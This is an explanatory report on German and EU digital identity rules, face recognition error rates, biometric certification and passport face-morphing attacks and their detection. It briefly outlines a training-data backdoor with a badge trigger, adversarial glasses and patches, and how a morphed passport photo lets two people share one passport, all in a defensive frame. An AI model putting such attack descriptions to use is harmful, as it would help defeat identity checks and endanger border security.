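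Some of this has since happened. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/798* (2026), in force since late April, covers people who raise an existing electronic identity from the level substantial to high through an additional remote check. The service must take the reference photo from the document's chip, so a video of the printed photo is not enough. An accredited body must confirm that the document checks work. In March, the association Bitkom had proposed a similar combination, adding a comparison with the chip photo to an electronic identity at the level substantial.

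The regulation leaves two of the agencies' concerns open. It allows either passive or active authentication of the chip, although passive authentication alone does not prove possession. Other parts of the procedure may provide that proof, but this clause does not guarantee it. The agencies had also asked for a mapping between the ETSI standard's levels and the EU's levels of assurance, but the Commission states that nobody has established their equivalence. Compulsory tests against presentation and injection attacks under the ETSI standard start only at the end of 2026, so there is little experience with them yet.

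Germany's wallet, d-you, is due to start on 2 January 2027. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *2027 geht es los* (2026) still gave that date on 3 December. Liang's *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’* (2026) reports around 40 partners at launch. According to Leisegang's *Das sind die Hürden zum Start der digitalen Brieftasche „d‑you“* (2026), the app will at first contain only the digital identity card, with the driving licence to follow.

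The BSI is also writing the rules for certifying the wallet, in guideline TR-03189. Bitkom commented on draft version 0.9.1 in May 2026 and asked whether Germany would recognise a wallet that another member state had certified. The BSI told Leisegang in September that it could publish the guideline only once the developers had finished the wallet, and that it planned to first publish it at the end of the year. That would leave a few days at most before the launch, which the government has said it might postpone if security risks remain.

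## Testing biometric systems and keeping manipulated photos out of passports

Online identity checks and automatic border gates depend on software that compares a live face with the photo in a document. How often the software errs depends on its quality, on a setting the operator chooses, and on whether the stored photo really shows only one person.

### From a photo to a decision

A face recognition model converts a photo into a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents the face. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats "template" and "embedding" as other names for the same thing. In training, the model learns to produce similar vectors for photos of the same person and dissimilar vectors for photos of different people. To compare two photos, the software calculates a similarity score from their vectors, often between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold,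 the system reports a match.

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between photos of the same person that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, so a border gate stops more impostors but also sends more legitimate travellers to the counter.

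In *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (2025), Schulz, Funk and colleagues measured both rates at a test centre that the BSI runs with the Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University of Applied Sciences. They compared 2,476 frontal studio photos with one another. With one commercial algorithm, pairs showing the same person scored 0.9885 on average, and pairs showing different people scored 0.0554. At a threshold of 0.755, the algorithm rejected no genuine pair. It wrongly matched 24 of about 6.1 million pairs of different people (an FMR of roughly 4 in a million), and all 24 errors involved identical twins.

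The twins' photos scored 0.964 on average when compared with each other. With a threshold of 0.98, the system would tell most of these pairs apart, but it would also reject a noticeable share of legitimate users, because the threshold is only 1.3 standard deviations below the average score for genuine pairs.

The studio lighting and the participants, who were 31 years old on average and mostly recruited on campus, make these best-case figures. The team also compared frontal photos with photos taken at the same moment from 45 degrees below. In 11.55 percent of these cases the algorithm could not produce a feature vector at all. The FNMR leaves out such failures to acquire (FTA), because no comparison takes place. The false rejection rate (FRR), which is what users experience, includes them:

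FRR = FTA + (1 − FTA) × FNMR

With an FNMR of about 6.3 percent, this gives 0.1155 + 0.8845 × 0.063, or about 17 percent. That is almost three times the FNMR, so a manufacturer that quoted only the FNMR would make the system look much more reliable than it is.

Scores for the same person also fell slightly over two and a half years, more with open-source algorithms than with commercial ones. Schulz and colleagues think the decline is compatible with the EU's renewal periods for identity cards. That is a long extrapolation from two and a half years, since the cards can be valid for ten.

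### Searching a database

Biometric identification compares one person with many references, which raises the chance of a false match. Suppose a system has an FMR of 1 in 100,000 and compares a person who is not enrolled with 10,000 references. The chance that a single comparison produces no false match is 0.99999. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all 10,000 produce no false match is 0.99999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.905. The person therefore has about a 9.5 percent chance of matching at least one stranger.

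To reduce the risk of the whole search to 1 in 100,000, the operator would need an FMR of about 1 in a billion per comparison. Real comparisons are not fully independent, because a database may contain relatives or many people whose faces the algorithm rates as similar. The problem also affects some systems that seem to do simple verification. *Feedback on BSI draft TR-03166* (2021), by the digital security industry association Eurosmart, points out that a door system without a card or PIN has to compare each face with those of all authorised users.

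### Weaknesses in the model

The BSI also describes risks that arise during an AI model's training or after its deployment. Unbalanced training data can make the model much less accurate for people of a certain age, gender or origin, and an overall error rate can hide this. For example, if the FNMR is 10 percent for a group that makes up a twentieth of the test and 1 percent for everyone else, the overall rate is only 1.45 percent.

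In a poisoning attack, an attacker manipulates the training data. One form is a backdoor, which makes the model respond to a trigger that only the attacker knows. The attacker might add photos of many people wearing the same unusual badge and label them all as one person. The trained model could then identify anyone wearing the badge as that person. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor, because nobody in the test photos wears the badge.

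An attacker can also manipulate the model's input during use, without changing the model. This works on the same principle as adversarial noise in image files, but the pattern can be a physical object. The BSI's examples are glasses with specially printed frames and a patch on a cap.

Developers can protect training data cryptographically along the supply chain, search the data for signs of manipulation, or generate synthetic faces themselves. They can also train the model on manipulated inputs to make it more robust. As with deepfake detectors, the BSI expects these countermeasures to make attacks harder but not impossible.

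Besides measuring average accuracy, an evaluator should therefore test the system on photos the developer has never had, report error rates separately for different groups, and include people wearing adversarial patterns. Since no set of test photos can rule out an unknown trigger, the evaluator also needs to know where the training data came from and who could change them. According to the Biometrie-Evaluations-Zentrum (2023), the test centre near Bonn, results hardly transfer from one system to another.

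The BSI noted that standards guaranteeing a specific level of security against AI-specific attacks were missing or still being prepared. CEN (2026), a European standards body, has since published the first part of its requirements for biometric products. A working draft of CEN's *European requirements for biometric products Part 3* contains a separate clause on evaluating products that use machine learning.

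### What a TR-03166 certificate covers

The BSI has written guideline TR-03166 for fingerprint and face recognition on devices, especially smartphones. It defines three biometric trust levels (normal, substantial and high), modelled on the EU's levels of assurance. Evaluators measure how accurately a device recognises people and how well it withstands presentation attacks. A manufacturer can combine face and finger, or several fingers, and can use organisational measures against repeated guessing. According to the BSI (2024), the service that relies on the device decides which level it needs.

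The test methods build on the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating IT security, and on ISO and CEN standards. As under TR-03147, the attack potential depends on how much effort an attack takes. An attack with a printed photo takes little time or skill, while one with a custom silicone mask may require a specialist and good measurements of the victim's face. A device that rejects the photo but accepts the mask withstands only the lower attack potential.

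Eurosmart's comments give figures from the 2021 draft, which the BSI may have changed since. For a single biometric feature, the draft allowed one false acceptance in 10,000 attempts at the normal level, one in 33,333 at substantial and one in 333,333 at high. The limit for the normal level is comparable to the chance of guessing a four-digit PIN on the first try. Eurosmart considered the high level impractical to test, and the arithmetic supports this. To show with 95 percent confidence that a device meets the limit of one in 333,333, a laboratory needs about a million independent comparisons without a false match. The 492 people enrolled at the BSI's test centre form only 120,786 different pairs.

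Eurosmart also objected that hardly any system can resist all presentation attacks above the attack potential "enhanced-basic", whereas the draft required resistance up to "moderate" for the level "high". The association represents companies that would have to meet the requirement, but it may well be right about the phones of the time. Lowering the requirement would not make those phones harder to deceive. Eurosmart's other proposal, to combine biometrics with a PIN, would add protection because an attacker would have to obtain both.

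A certificate shows that the tested version met the requirements of its level against the attacks the evaluators tried. It does not cover later versions, new kinds of forgery or weaknesses in the app that uses the result. The evaluation guidance from the BSI (2024) currently supports only face and finger. A low false match rate also helps little if the device allows unlimited attempts. In a white paper covered by heise online's *BSI*, the agency recommends limiting the number of attempts or the time allowed for them. It declines to judge the security of biometrics in general because products and uses differ too much.

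### How one passport photo can match two people

All these tests rely on the assumption that the stored reference shows one person. That assumption fails for a face morph, a single photo blended from two people's faces. In one common method, software marks points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth in both photos, moves them to positions in between, and blends the colours. Generative AI can also produce morphs. A good morph's feature vector is similar enough to both people's feature vectors that each person scores above the threshold.

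Ngan and Grother (2025) explain in the NIST guide *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that morphs work best with two people of the same sex and of similar age and ethnic background. The two faces don't have to be blended equally. Uwe Seidel of Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office says in Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* that 30 percent of another person's facial features can be enough for a match.

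A stricter threshold would stop some morphs but would also reject travellers whose faces have changed since their passport photo. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that leading algorithms now miss far fewer genuine matches than they did seven years ago but are hardly less vulnerable to morphs. NIST hopes that software able to tell twins apart would also reject morphs, since both tasks require finer distinctions between similar faces.

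The key deception happens when someone applies for the passport. Suppose a wanted man has a friend who looks like him and has no criminal record. The friend applies with a morph of their faces, and the clerk sees a reasonable likeness. The state then issues a genuine passport in the friend's name, with the morph digitally signed and stored on the chip. At the border, the wanted man shows this passport and his own unaltered face. The signature is valid, and a test for masks or screens finds nothing because he uses neither. The border authority can discover the fraud only if it doubts the passport photo itself.

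Ngan and Grother cite a German case from 2018 in which activists got a photomontage into a passport. Nobody knows how often criminals do this, and the biometrics researcher Christoph Busch considers the question impossible to answer. In a survey at a NIST conference, 10 of 112 respondents said they had seen more than 200 morphing attacks in 2024. This suggests that such attacks are a real problem for some organisations, but the result doesn't show how common they are among passport applications.

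### The two German routes for passport photos

Germany responded by stopping applicants from bringing their own photos. Since 1 May 2025, a law published in December 2020 has required applicants for passports, identity cards and residence permits to have their photo taken either at the authority, under guideline TR-03121, or by a photographer who transmits it electronically, under TR-03170.

At the authority, a device takes the photo and passes it directly into the application. PointID, the system from the state-owned printer Bundesdruckerei, records up to 30 images in one second and selects the best. It also checks for presentation attacks. According to the BSI, such devices must be certified under the 2023 version of TR-03121 or a later one, with an 18-month transition period that ended at the start of November 2026.

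This route gives the applicant no file to edit. An applicant could still attempt a presentation attack, such as holding a tablet with a morph up to the camera, or try to have someone else photographed. Devices must therefore be observable at all times, which according to one manufacturer ruled out many lobbies and waiting areas. Some authorities nevertheless use such spaces. *Digitales Passbild erforderlich*, a notice from Brandenburg, describes a self-service photo box in the waiting area that applicants can use a day or two before their appointment. Ngan and Grother trust unattended capture only if the device detects presentation attacks, and even then less than capture in front of staff. A clerk should also compare the finished photo with the applicant.

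On the other route, the photographer uploads the picture to a secure cloud, and the customer receives a printed code that the authority scans to retrieve it. TR-03170 sets requirements for the cloud service and the software. According to the BSI, certification confirms that transmission complies with data protection rules and is secure against tampering. Secure transmission stops the customer from swapping the photo on the way to the authority, but it cannot stop a dishonest photographer, or malware on the studio's computer, from altering the photo before the upload. Signed photos have the same limitation. Ngan and Grother recommend training and vetting photographers, as well as direct transmission.

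Using a photographer therefore carries a higher risk of a digital morph, and using a poorly supervised device carries a higher risk of a presentation attack. A supervised device at the authority is safest because it avoids the first risk and reduces the second. Neither route stops a traveller from using the genuine passport of a twin or a close look-alike.

The change took time to reach every office. In August 2025, authorities captured only about half of the photos on site, according to Biometric Update. The rest came from digital cameras, scans or the cloud. Applicants pay 6 euros for a photo taken at the authority. Photo studios pay extra to use the cloud, according to a Bundestag paper. The manufacturer Speed Biometrics, which sells its own photo terminals, was irritated that the government introduced the requirement together with a federal contract for Bundesdruckerei.

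### Detecting morphs by software

Passports with older photos will remain valid for years, and other countries still accept photos that applicants supply, so authorities need to detect morphs already in circulation. Single-image detectors look for artefacts in the suspicious photo alone. Differential detectors compare it with a second photo known to be genuine, such as one taken at a border gate.

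According to NIST's August 2025 announcement, the best single-image detectors find up to 100 percent of morphs while wrongly flagging 1 percent of genuine photos, but only if their training included examples from the same morphing software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, the detection rate can fall well below 40 percent. The best differential detectors find between 72 and 90 percent across different kinds of software. They are more consistent because they usually compare the identity in the two photos and so depend less on traces left by a particular tool. Retouching a morph, or printing and scanning it, can remove these traces.

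In May 2026, NIST's Mei Ngan said that a leading differential detector caught about 72 percent of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. If 10,000 renewal applications contained ten morphs, this detector would find about seven and raise about 100 false alarms. Most of the alarms would be false, as with deepfake detectors on a large platform. Ngan suggested running detectors in the background at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

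Ngan and Grother advise a passport office to set the threshold according to how many cases its staff can investigate. Staff can then look for a missing scar or a differently shaped ear, compare the photo with earlier ones of the applicant, or search the database for a second person who matches it. In a renewal, a differential detector can also compare the new photo with earlier ones, provided they are not morphs themselves. A first-time applicant has no earlier photo, so the office may have to invite them to have a new one taken under supervision.

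The choice of test images also affects how good a detector looks. A clumsy morph that no border gate would accept is often easy to detect but poses little danger. ISO/IEC's *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks* (2025) therefore lets testers exclude unsuccessful morphs when they calculate the share a detector misses. For example, they can count only morphs that matched both people in at least three attempts on at least two recognition systems. The standard also states that such a test is not a security evaluation.

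NIST considers prevention more effective than detection, which supports the German approach. Supervised photography works against any morphing software, including tools not yet used to train or test any detector. Ngan and Grother suggest that border gates might skip morph detection for passports from countries that take all photos under supervision, which could reduce false alarms. Germany would not fully qualify yet, because its older passports remain in use and photographers still supply some of the new pictures.
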